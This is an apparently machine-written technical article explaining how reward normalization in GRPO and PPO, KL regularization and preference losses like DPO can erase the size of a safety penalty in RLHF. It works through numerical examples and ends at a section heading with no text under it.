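# How reward normalization, clipping and preference losses erase penalty magnitude in RLHF

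## From a penalty to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate sample answers. In RLHF, the network generates its own answers, and developers attach a score to each and adjust the network so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the technique from early control problems to ChatGPT, whose release made it widely known, and treats it as one part of the longer process of "post-training".

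Most of these judgements are matters of degree, such as whether one answer is clearer or more polite than another. But developers want the model never to produce certain outputs, called violations here, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent. To express "never" in RLHF, developers commonly either give the violation a very large negative reward (a penalty of size P) or mark it as the loser in a comparison with an acceptable answer. Several standard training steps rescale rewards, cap them or keep only their order, and after such a step a penalty of 1,000 may change the model no more than a penalty of 10. In other settings, one huge penalty dominates training.

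### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution π(y) over the possible completions y of a prompt. In each round of training, the policy generates completions for a set of prompts, a scoring function gives each completion a reward r(y), and an optimizer then changes the network's parameters. A video game can give a reward after every move, but RLHF usually treats a whole completion as one action with one reward, as Lambert explains. In the simpler algorithms, every token of the completion gets the same credit or blame, so a penalty for one forbidden sentence also applies to the harmless sentences around it.

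The aim is to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible completions. Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient of J (the direction in which to change the parameters) is Σ ∇π(y) r(y). Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), by the chain rule, and this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

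∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

In the policy gradient, the reward is a number that multiplies ∇log π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes completion y more probable.

Used raw, the formula is noisy. If all rewards happen to lie between 100 and 101, every sampled completion gets a strong upward push, the good ones only slightly stronger than the bad, and the difference emerges only over a great many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, typically an average reward for the prompt. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's samples is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. What remains, A(y) = r(y) − b, is the advantage: how much better or worse the completion scored than usual. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, give the reduction of variance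 as the reason for using advantages in place of raw returns. The update becomes

change in parameters ∝ A(y) ∇log π(y)

The update makes a completion more probable if its advantage, A, is positive and less probable if A is negative. A penalty can affect the policy only through A, so the model can learn from the penalty's size only to the extent that A preserves it.

### Eight completions, one violation

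Suppose the policy generates eight completions to one prompt. Seven are harmless and get a reward of 0, and one is a violation and gets −P, where P is 1, 10 or 1,000. This example recurs throughout.

The mean reward is −P/8. With the mean as baseline, the violation has an advantage of −7P/8 and each harmless completion has an advantage of +P/8. For P = 1 these are −0.875 and +0.125, and for P = 1,000 they are −875 and +125. The plain policy gradient therefore scales in proportion to P. It also pushes up the probability of the harmless completions more strongly as P grows, although those completions are no better.

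Consider a toy policy that has one adjustable score for each of the eight completions and starts with all eight equally probable. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the log-odds of the violation against any harmless completion by 0.1 × P/8. At P = 1 the reduction is 0.0125. At P = 1,000 it is 12.5, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 270,000. This does no harm in the toy policy, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a step that large could wreck its behavior on unrelated prompts. Developers therefore have a sound practical reason to rescale, and Lambert describes the common practice of bringing rewards or advantages to zero mean and unit variance as a way to improve stability. But rescaling also changes the number the developers used to express how bad the violation was.

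### Why the size should matter

So far P has governed only the speed of learning. It can also govern where learning ends, because RLHF in its classic form does not maximize reward alone. It maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's samples, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly that drift is penalized (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Zheng and colleagues say the KL term encourages exploration and keeps the policy near the kind of text the scoring model was trained on.

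This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Write the KL term out as an average, divide the whole objective by −β, and the task becomes to minimize the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(r(y)/β). With a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the expression turns into the divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only where the two distributions coincide. Hence the optimum:

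π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each output's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times an exponential of its reward. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates this result. Under this interpretation, a penalty of P is evidence that divides the odds of the violation by exp(P/β).

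Applied to the running example, with a reference policy that produces the violation one time in eight, the formula gives these values:

| P | Advantage of the violation | Advantage of each harmless completion | Probability of the violation at the optimum, β = 1 | The same, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.875 | +0.125 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | −8.75 | +1.25 | 6.5 in a million | 5% |
| 1,000 | −875 | +125 | about 10⁻⁴³⁵ | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

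The difference between P = 10 and P = 1,000 matters at scale, even though both probabilities are tiny at β = 1. If users sent this prompt a billion times, the policy trained with P = 10 would produce about 6,500 violations and the one trained with P = 1,000 would produce none. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk when a deployed model receives billions of queries.

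The results in the table follow from the KL term, which subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each completion's reward. Once a violation is rarer than it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is negative, so the term raises the violation's reward. The rarer the violation, the larger the increase, and suppression stops when the increase offsets the penalty. At β = 1, this happens for a penalty of 10 once the odds of a violation have fallen about 22,000-fold. For a penalty of 1,000, the odds must fall by a factor of more than 10^400.

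The last two columns also show that P matters only relative to β. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the objective by the reward scale and keeps only the ratio. A developer could therefore leave P at 1 and shrink β instead. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies rewards that only separate valid from invalid outputs, shows that once β is small enough, any gain in the share of valid outputs outweighs closeness to the original model. But a small β weakens the constraint toward the reference policy for every output, including the harmless ones. The same analysis predicts that the model will then collapse onto a few valid answers if the network cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. A large P applied only to violations is more precise, provided that its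 size reaches the optimizer.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the formula. First, it describes the end point of perfect optimization, whereas training works from samples. Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual algorithms directly lower the probability of a bad output only when the policy generates it. In their toy experiment, a small model, DistilGPT2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first but barely reduced it after that. Second, Lambert reports that many developers now train without the KL term, especially for reasoning tasks. Korbak and colleagues note that without this term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Under that policy, the violation in the example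 has zero probability whether P is 1 or 1,000.

The size of the penalty still matters in that case whenever the model cannot avoid violations one at a time. A more forthcoming style of answering might earn one extra point per answer but lead to a violation once in a hundred answers. Its expected gain per answer is then 1 − P/100. At P = 10 the style gains 0.9 points and training should reinforce it, while at P = 1,000 it loses 9 points and training should suppress it. The size of the penalty determines how much other reward is needed to outweigh a violation, and training a network that shares its parameters across prompts involves such trade-offs all the time. This seems the stronger of the two arguments that size matters, since it depends on neither the KL term nor an exact optimum.

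### Four methods

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) applies the policy gradient several times to the same batch of completions. It stops reinforcing a change to a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the earlier one passes a set limit. A second network, the value function, provides the baseline by predicting the remaining reward at each token. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes PPO as one approximate optimizer of the KL-regularized objective.

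Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of completions to the same prompt, like the eight above, and computes each completion's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's limit on probability ratios.

A reward model is a network that scores each completion. Developers usually train it on pairs of completions in which a person or another AI system has picked the better one. This training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one completion to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. PPO or GRPO can then use the scores as rewards.

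Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. It rearranges the formula for π_opt so that β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) takes the place of the reward. Lambert notes that DPO gives every pair equal weight, even where the developers could have given a more detailed label than "better" and "worse".

### Loss of size and loss of category

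A penalty of 1,000 on a violation encodes how bad the output is and what kind of output it is, and training can lose either one separately. Loss of size occurs when P = 10 and P = 1,000 lead to the same update, and loss of category occurs when training treats "forbidden" the same as "slightly worse".

We can test whether a method loses the category by replacing the violation in the running example with an eighth harmless answer that is merely clumsy and has reward −0.1. Under the plain policy gradient, the clumsy answer's advantage is −0.0875, a hundredth of the violation's at P = 10. If a method gives both answers the same update, it no longer distinguishes a violation from a clumsy answer. A method can also lose the penalty's size but keep the category. For example, clipping rewards at a minimum of −10 makes penalties of 10 and 1,000 identical but leaves both well below the clumsy answer's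 −0.1.

A developer can also specify a forbidden category without a penalty size. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never generate a curse word. Instead of using an exponential of the reward, they multiply the reference probability by 0 for any text with a curse and by 1 for any other text, then rescale. Curses get probability exactly zero, and all other texts keep their relative frequencies. No finite penalty can do this through the KL-regularized objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, for a finite set of actions, that if the reference policy gives every output some probability, the optimum does too. For a developer who means "never", the category is therefore more valuable than the size, and a large P is a numerical substitute for it.

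Methods that start from numerical rewards mainly risk losing the size of a penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, most of which comes from the penalty itself. PPO's definition doesn't include this division, but many implementations standardize rewards or advantages over the batch, and PPO's limit on probability ratios is the same for mild and serious faults. In small groups, GRPO can also erase the distinction between kinds of fault. If seven rewards are equal and one is lower, the lower one has the same value after division whether the answer was a violation or just clumsy.

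Methods that learn from comparisons risk losing the distinction between a prohibited response and a merely worse one from the start, because their data contain no penalty P. Whether an annotator prefers a refusal to nerve-agent instructions or a crisp paragraph to a wordy one, the record contains only a winner and a loser. A reward model may still learn a wider gap for the first pair if its other comparisons support one, whereas DPO uses only the pairs and the reference policy. Developers who add a hand-written penalty to a reward model's score restore the distinction, but they then depend on the optimizer to preserve the penalty's size.

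## Why standardized rewards lose the size of a penalty

In a group with mean reward m and standard deviation s, GRPO gives completion i the advantage

z_i = (r_i − m) / s

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the developers multiply every reward in the group by a positive number a and then add b. The mean becomes am + b, and every distance from the mean is multiplied by a, so the standard deviation is also multiplied by a. Subtracting the new mean cancels b, and dividing by the new standard deviation cancels a, so the new advantage is a(r_i − m)/(as), which equals the original z_i.

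*SetGRPO* (2026) reports that four such transformations caused no systematic change in the training coefficients in a numerical check on stored groups of responses. The cancellation is slightly inexact because software usually adds a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero. This constant matters when the rewards in a group are almost identical.

Standardization keeps proportions within a group. If one answer lies ten times as far below the mean as another, it still does afterwards. A penalty therefore keeps its size relative to the other reward differences in its group, but loses its absolute size, so it can no longer be compared with penalties in other groups.

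### One violation among eight

In the running example, seven completions have reward 0 and one has −P, so the penalty is the only source of reward differences. Raising P from 10 to 1,000 therefore multiplies every reward by 100 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

The advantages themselves follow from a short calculation for a group of G completions. The mean is −P/G. The violation lies P(G−1)/G below it and each harmless completion lies P/G above it. The average squared distance works out to P²(G−1)/G², so s = P√(G−1)/G. After division, P cancels:

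- the violation gets −√(G−1), which is −2.65 for G = 8
- each harmless completion gets +1/√(G−1), which is +0.38

The merely clumsy answer would get the same −2.65.

Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared distances by G − 1 instead of G. The violation's standardized reward is then −(G−1)/√G, or −2.47 when G = 8. A formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), which studies groups of correct answers padded with artificial failures, gives the same value for one failure among eight.

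In a group of G rewards, no reward, however extreme, can have an advantage larger than √(G−1) in absolute value. When the standard deviation is calculated with the population formula, the standardized scores sum to 0 and their squares sum to G. If one score is z, the other G − 1 scores must sum to −z, so their squares must sum to at least z²/(G−1). Hence z² + z²/(G−1) ≤ G, which gives |z| ≤ √(G−1). Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* and show that a single reward's score approaches it as that reward moves away from the rest.

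*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardizing the rewards in a group of two preserves only the sign of their difference. In an example from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) that uses the sample standard deviation, rewards of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and +0.71, and so do rewards of 0 and 2.

The ceiling on a standardized score depends on how many numbers the software standardizes together, which may differ from the stated group size. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents in groups of four attempts on tasks with up to 50 steps. With the sample standard deviation, four numbers cannot produce a score beyond 1.5 in either direction. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction because the software had pooled every step of every attempt, up to 200 numbers, which raises the ceiling to about 14. Developers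 therefore need to know the pool size to calculate the largest penalty that training can apply.

### Rarity in place of severity

If k of the G completions are violations, all with the same penalty, the same calculation gives each violation −√((G−k)/k) and each harmless completion +√(k/(G−k)). It also applies to a whole batch, such as 512 completions to many different prompts:

| Violations | Advantage of each violation | Advantage of each harmless completion |
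|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 64 of 512 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 8 of 512 | −7.94 | +0.13 |
| 1 of 512 | −22.6 | +0.04 |

These numbers depend only on the share of violations in the batch. Each of 64 sets of nerve-agent instructions in a batch would get −2.65, while a single formatting error in an otherwise uniform batch would get −22.6.

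The effect also changes during training. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observes that as GRPO improves accuracy, the few remaining failures get increasingly large negative advantages, and it warns that the resulting corrections are sparse and possibly unstable. In its formula, these advantages approach minus infinity as the share of failures approaches zero. But in a group of eight with at least one failure, that share is at least one eighth, so the advantage cannot go below −2.65.

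A large advantage for one completion does not mean a large update for its group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update for groups with only two reward values. For a group of G completions with k violations, the update is the average direction that favors harmless completions minus the average direction that favors violations, multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G. This factor is 0.33 for one violation among eight completions and 0.5 for an even split. With mean subtraction alone, the factor would be P·k(G−k)/G², where P is the penalty, which gives 0.11P and 0.25P. Dividing by the standard deviation s therefore raises the lone violation's group from 44% to 66% of the update for an even split, so it favors rare faults only moderately.

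Extra weight on rare faults is reasonable for safety training, since it keeps some pressure against violations as they disappear. But the weight comes from the arithmetic of standardization, so developers cannot adjust it by changing P.

### What a large penalty does to the other answers

Real groups rarely contain seven equally good answers. Suppose the seven harmless completions differ in helpfulness and have rewards of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The eighth completion again gets −P, with P = 0.1 for the clumsy answer.

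| P | Advantage of the eighth completion | Best harmless answer | Worst harmless answer | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.46 | +1.64 | −1.51 | 3.16 |
| 1 | −2.30 | +1.12 | −0.46 | 1.58 |
| 10 | −2.64 | +0.47 | +0.29 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | +0.379 | +0.377 | 0.0018 |

Adding ordinary variation in rewards to the simpler example gives the clumsy answer a much milder advantage than a violation, so the two now affect training differently. Standardization still removes almost all of the difference between P = 10 and P = 1,000.

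A general formula shows where the flattening sets in. Let d be the distance from the violation's reward to the average harmless reward, and let h be the standard deviation of the harmless rewards. The violation's advantage is

−√(G−1) · d / √(d² + Gh²)

This grows in proportion to d when d is small, but barely grows once d is well above √G·h, which is 0.57 in this group. At P = 4, the violation already has 99% of its largest possible advantage.

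Beyond that point, increasing P mainly affects the harmless answers. The gap between the highest and lowest of their standardized rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/P, because their raw rewards still differ by 0.6 while s keeps growing. At P = 1,000, the update for this prompt moves the model away from the violation and toward all seven other answers almost equally, however helpful they are. Standardization therefore removes the penalty's absolute size, but a large penalty can still make the differences between the other answers in its group negligible.

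Li and colleagues prove that differences among the remaining rewards always vanish in this way as one reward goes to infinity. They treat the extreme reward as an error and want to protect training from it, but the same algebra applies when a safety developer sets it deliberately. They also prove that no shared scale can avoid the problem. Even with a center that the outlier barely moves, such as a median, the outlier's advantage grows without limit if the scale stays moderate, and the other advantages go to zero if the scale is large enough to contain the outlier.

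To avoid this, they compress large rewards before scaling. They replace each distance u from the center with u/√(1 + (u/κ)²), which hardly changes small distances but never exceeds κ. In the example, with the center at 0 and κ = 1, a penalty of 1,000 then gives the violation a scaled reward of −2.52 and leaves a gap of 1.45 between the best and worst harmless answers. This keeps the harmless answers distinguishable by helpfulness but still loses the size of the penalty, since P = 10 also gives −2.52.

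The compression matters more when violations are common. If one group in a thousand contains a violation, the model loses very little of its helpfulness training. If violations occur in most groups, as they might at the start of safety training, a very large P could nearly stop the model from learning which harmless answers are better.

### Other ways to normalize

Trainers differ in which numbers they average and what they divide by. This comparison uses a batch of 64 prompts with eight completions each. Every group of eight includes the seven rewards for harmless completions from the last example. The eighth reward is 0 in 63 of the groups and the penalty for a violation in the remaining group.

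| Method | Violation, P = 10 | Violation, P = 1,000 | Gap between best and worst harmless answer, P = 10 | The same, P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, group standard deviation | −2.64 | −2.65 | 0.18 | 0.0018 |
| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | −20.8 | −22.6 | 1.25 | 0.014 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | −18.2 | −19.8 | 1.25 | 0.014 |
| Batch whitening without a mean shift | −20.8 | −24.6 | 1.25 | 0.014 |
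| Running statistics, first violation | −52 | −226 | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| Group median, median absolute deviation | −50 | −5,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Group mean only | −8.75 | −875 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

**Batch standardization** has a higher ceiling and reaches it at a larger penalty, because G in √G·h is now the batch size. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces an OpenAI summarization project, reports reward-model scores with standard deviations between about 1.4 and 1.9. With a typical spread of 1.66 and one score per completion in a batch of 512, a lone penalty of 10 would give −5.8 and a penalty of 1,000 would give −22.6, so a hundredfold difference in P becomes about fourfold. The drawback is that one violation compresses the other rewards across the whole batch. In the table's batch, a violation with P = 1,000 reduces the gap between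 good and bad harmless answers from 3.2 to 0.014 for all 64 prompts, while group standardization limits this effect to the violation's own group.

**A group mean with a batch standard deviation** compares each answer with others to the same prompt, but avoids dividing by a standard deviation computed from only eight rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, recommend this combination after experiments with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They found that on easy problems, where nearly all answers earn the same reward, the standard deviation becomes very small and dividing by it inflates the updates. Removing the division made training more stable on easy problems and had little effect on hard ones. They measured accuracy on math problems, so their results support the method's stability but aren't evidence of how it handles penalties. As the table shows, this method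 loses P almost as completely as full batch standardization.

**Whitening without a mean shift** is an optional step for rewards in the code that Huang and colleagues describe. The function subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and adds the original mean back. With P = 1,000 the mean is about −1.95, so the whitened rewards retain some information about P. But the function adds the same −1.95 to every completion's reward in the batch, so this information doesn't help distinguish a violation from a harmless answer. PPO then whitens the advantages without restoring the mean. In the reproduction, models trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but they performed about equally well once the researchers accounted for length.

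With **running statistics**, the trainer keeps the mean and standard deviation from earlier batches and updates them gradually. The table assumes that the old variance keeps 99% of the weight and that the trainer updates it before dividing. The advantage for the first violation after a long harmless stretch then still depends partly on P. If every later batch also contains a violation, the running estimate catches up and the advantages settle at the values for ordinary batch standardization. How long this takes depends on a smoothing constant that developers probably did not choose with penalties in mind.

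**The median absolute deviation** is the median distance from the median, and a single extreme reward hardly affects it. *MC-GRPO* (2026) uses it because rare high rewards can dominate the standard deviation of a small group. When a violation is rare, this method, unlike ordinary standardization, preserves the full size of P and the ranking of the harmless answers, but it no longer caps advantages. In the original running example, where seven rewards are equal, the median absolute deviation is zero and only the tiny constant in the denominator prevents an infinite advantage.

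**Mean subtraction alone** is the simplest way to keep P. Bay and Yearick show that it matches the "leave-one-out" method, which compares each completion with the average of the others, up to a factor of G/(G−1). In the running example, the average of the others is 0, so the leave-one-out advantage of the violation is −P. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when a reward model supplied dense, noisy scores, but had little effect with sparse, noise-free rewards. Its explanation is that division scales small differences up to the same size as large ones, even when they are only noise. Without division, developers need another way to handle the advantage of −875.

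A developer who wants to keep standardization can restore a penalty's size by scaling the advantages afterwards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a multiplier meant to give some prompts more weight. With right-or-wrong rewards, group standardization canceled the multiplier, so the method applies it to the standardized advantages instead. Reshaping the rewards beforehand doesn't help when a group has only two distinct reward values, because any change that keeps their order amounts to a shift and a positive rescaling, which standardization removes. With more than two values, the effect of a nonlinear transformation can survive standardization.

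### The balance with the reference policy

Dividing the rewards also changes their balance with the KL term. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that for large groups, GRPO follows the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by 1/s. GRPO adds the KL term to the loss separately, so the division does not reach it. The combined update is

∇E[r]/s − β∇KL = (1/s) · (∇E[r] − βs∇KL)

The effective KL coefficient is thus βs. If nearly all of the variation in rewards comes from the penalty, s grows in proportion to P, and so does the effective KL coefficient. The ratio of the penalty to that coefficient, which determined the optimum in the unstandardized case, then no longer depends on P.

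To calculate the new end point for groups of eight, let p be the probability of a violation, which starts at the reference value of one eighth, and let D be the amount by which training has lowered its log-odds. The KL term pushes p back up with strength βp(1−p)D. An unstandardized penalty offsets this push at D = P/β, as before. With standardization, Bay and Yearick's formula gives a downward push of √(k(8−k))/8, averaged over k, the number of violations in a group, and this does not depend on P. Setting the two pushes equal gives D ≈ 2.6 at β = 1 and D ≈ 0.23 at β = 10.

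| Probability of a violation | Without standardization, P = 1,000 | With group standardization, any P |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | about 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 1.0% |
| β = 10 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10% |

At β = 1, standardized training ends at the same violation rate as unstandardized training with a penalty of about 2.6, even if the developers set P to 1,000. They can still make violations rarer by using a smaller β or a larger group, but not by raising P. The calculation leaves out sampling noise, helpfulness differences and PPO's limit on probability ratios, so real runs will not stop at exactly these values.

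If the KL penalty is instead part of the reward, as in the PPO code that Huang and colleagues reproduced, whitening divides P and β by the same number. This preserves their ratio within a batch but not across batches. A violation raises the standard deviation of its batch, which shrinks the KL penalties there relative to those in batches without violations. As violations become rarer, P is absent from more batches, and the KL penalty counts heavily in those batches.

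### Adding a cost to a reward

Developers often write the penalty as a coefficient. They give each completion a helpfulness reward R and a cost C, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and train on S = R − λC, where λ corresponds to P. If the trainer standardizes S, the effective coefficient on C is no longer λ.

To see what it is, write each component as its own standardized score times its own standard deviation: R minus its mean is σ_R·Z_R, and C minus its mean is σ_C·Z_C. Dividing the distance of S from its mean by σ_S gives

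advantage = (σ_R/σ_S) · Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S) · Z_C

The effective weight of the cost is λσ_C/σ_S. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of costs. The denominator also contains λ, since σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ·Cov(R, C). The effective weight therefore approaches 1 as λ grows.

In the group with seven different harmless answers, σ_R is 0.187 and σ_C is 0.331 if the violation's own helpfulness is 0. At λ = 1, the cost has an effective weight of 0.87 and helpfulness has 0.49. At λ = 10, the weights are 0.998 and 0.056. Doubling λ to 20 raises the weight of the cost by about a tenth of a percent and halves the weight of helpfulness. The ratio of the two weights is still proportional to λ, but past a certain point, raising λ to punish violations harder does little except reduce the training for helpfulness.

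The same formula explains why a component with a large spread dominates the advantage, even if nobody intended it to. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the final advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. The paper simulates two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, for which the predicted correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. It also proves that rescaling one component can change which outputs GRPO prefers. The invariance proof at the start applies only when all rewards change together, so the choice of λ still matters under standardization.

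Since σ_C and σ_S vary from group to group, the same λ has a different effect on each prompt. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can zoom into images, and subtracted 0.05 from its reward for each zoom that did not verifiably help. In a group where half of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so one extra penalty lowers an answer's advantage by about 0.1. In a group where all eight are correct and only one has an extra penalty, that answer gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The difference is 3.0, so the same penalty has 30 times the effect because the answers are equally correct. Peng and colleagues prove that when answers in a group differ only in their number of penalties, the advantage does not depend on the size of the penalty. They standardize correctness but only subtract the mean from the penalties, so each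 extra penalty lowers an answer's advantage by exactly 0.05 relative to an otherwise identical answer.

Standardization can thus enlarge the effect of a small coefficient as easily as it shrinks the effect of a large one. Wang proves that in groups where every attempt fails, reducing the coefficient of a small bonus changes nothing as long as the bonus accounts for most of the variation. If another term accounts for most of the variation, the coefficient again has no real effect on the advantage. It matters only while the bonus and the other term are of similar size.

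Girgis and colleagues standardize reward and cost separately and apply the coefficients afterwards. In the running example, the cost term then contributes −2.65λ to the violation's advantage. This contribution is proportional to λ, but the 2.65 still depends on how rare the violation was in its group.

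## Groups in which every completion or none is a violation

Suppose all eight completions in the running example are violations that give nerve-agent instructions, so every reward is −1,000. The group mean is then also −1,000, so every advantage is 0 and the group adds nothing to the policy gradient.

Mean subtraction alone causes this. Dropping the division by the standard deviation restores P in a group with one violation, but it doesn't help here because every reward already equals the mean. The leave-one-out baseline also gives zero, since the other seven completions average −1,000. Eight harmless answers with reward 0 produce the same eight zero advantages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* that GRPO therefore can't distinguish an entirely safe group from an entirely unsafe one.

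### How often groups are uniform

If each of the G completions to a prompt is independently a violation with probability v, the group contains no violations with probability (1−v)^G and only violations with probability v^G. It is mixed with the remaining probability, 1 − v^G − (1−v)^G. The table applies this to groups of eight and a batch of 512 prompts.

| Violation rate | Groups with no violation | Groups with only violations | Mixed groups in the batch | Share of violations with zero advantage |
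|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | about 0 | 4 | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | about 0 | 40 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | about 0 | 292 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 508 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | about 0 | 43.0% | 292 | 48% |
| 0.99 | about 0 | 92.3% | 40 | 93% |

The last column is v^(G−1), the probability that the other seven completions are violations as well.

At a violation rate of 0.001, the batch of 4,096 completions contains about four violations. Each is almost certainly the only one in its group and gets an advantage of −2.65, so GRPO penalizes them all. The problem is their small number. Selecting extreme outputs across prompts would give rare violations more weight. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) contrasts GRPO with an earlier setup that sampled 160 completions, one per prompt, and trained only on the ten best and ten worst.

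On the prompts where the model behaves worst, with a violation rate of 0.9, GRPO applies no penalty to almost half of the violations.

Prompts differ in how often they elicit violations, which makes uniform groups more common than the average violation rate suggests. If one prompt in ten always elicits a violation and the others never do, the average rate is 0.1. The table gives 57% mixed groups for that rate, but in this case there are none. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that variation between prompts can only raise the share of uniform groups. For Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the average success rate implied 56% uniform groups with groups of two. The measured share was 90%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved another 22.5%.

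Uniform groups are common in safety training too. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a reward that only separated safe from unsafe answers, and half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. Uniform groups can also persist through training. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), Feng, Jain and colleagues used groups of 16 on math problems, and the share of all-wrong groups fell only from about 45% to 35% during training.

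### Baselines from outside the group

Mean subtraction without division loses less on average than this suggests. The leave-one-out baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so mixed groups make up for those with zero advantage. For example, with P = 1,000, a single refusal among seven violations has an advantage of +875 under the group mean. But mixed groups have to occur during training, and at a violation rate of 0.999 only one group in 125 is mixed. Standardization also cuts the refusal's advantage from +875 to +2.65, so the rare mixed groups no longer make up for the others in proportion to P.

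A baseline that includes data from outside the group can immediately give all eight violations a negative advantage. If the other 63 groups in a batch of 512 completions are harmless, subtracting the batch mean gives each violation an advantage of −984, and also dividing by the batch standard deviation makes it −7.94. PPO's value function can also serve as this baseline. If it predicts −200 for the prompt, the eight violations have advantages of roughly −800. If the prompt always leads to a violation, training moves the prediction toward −1,000 and the advantages toward zero.

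*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu et al., 2026) notes that when every completion in a group gets the same reward, subtracting the group mean makes all the advantages zero, and dividing by a batch standard deviation leaves them at zero. The paper also leaves these groups out of the batch statistics, since the extra zeros would shrink the standard deviation and inflate every other advantage.

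Even when the advantage is zero, other terms in the loss still update the model on that prompt. The KL term pulls the policy toward the reference policy, even if the reference policy mostly produces violations. Some trainers add an entropy bonus, which rewards a more even spread of probability over outputs. Chen and colleagues derive the combined effect when every reachable answer is an equally penalized violation. The policy moves toward the reference probabilities raised to a power α and rescaled, where α is the KL coefficient divided by the sum of the KL and entropy coefficients. With equal coefficients, two kinds of violation with reference probabilities of 80% and 20% end at 67% and 33%. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs on difficult harmful prompts, unsafe answers stayed common and became more varied in meaning, as the derivation predicts.

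### Reinforcing the least bad violation

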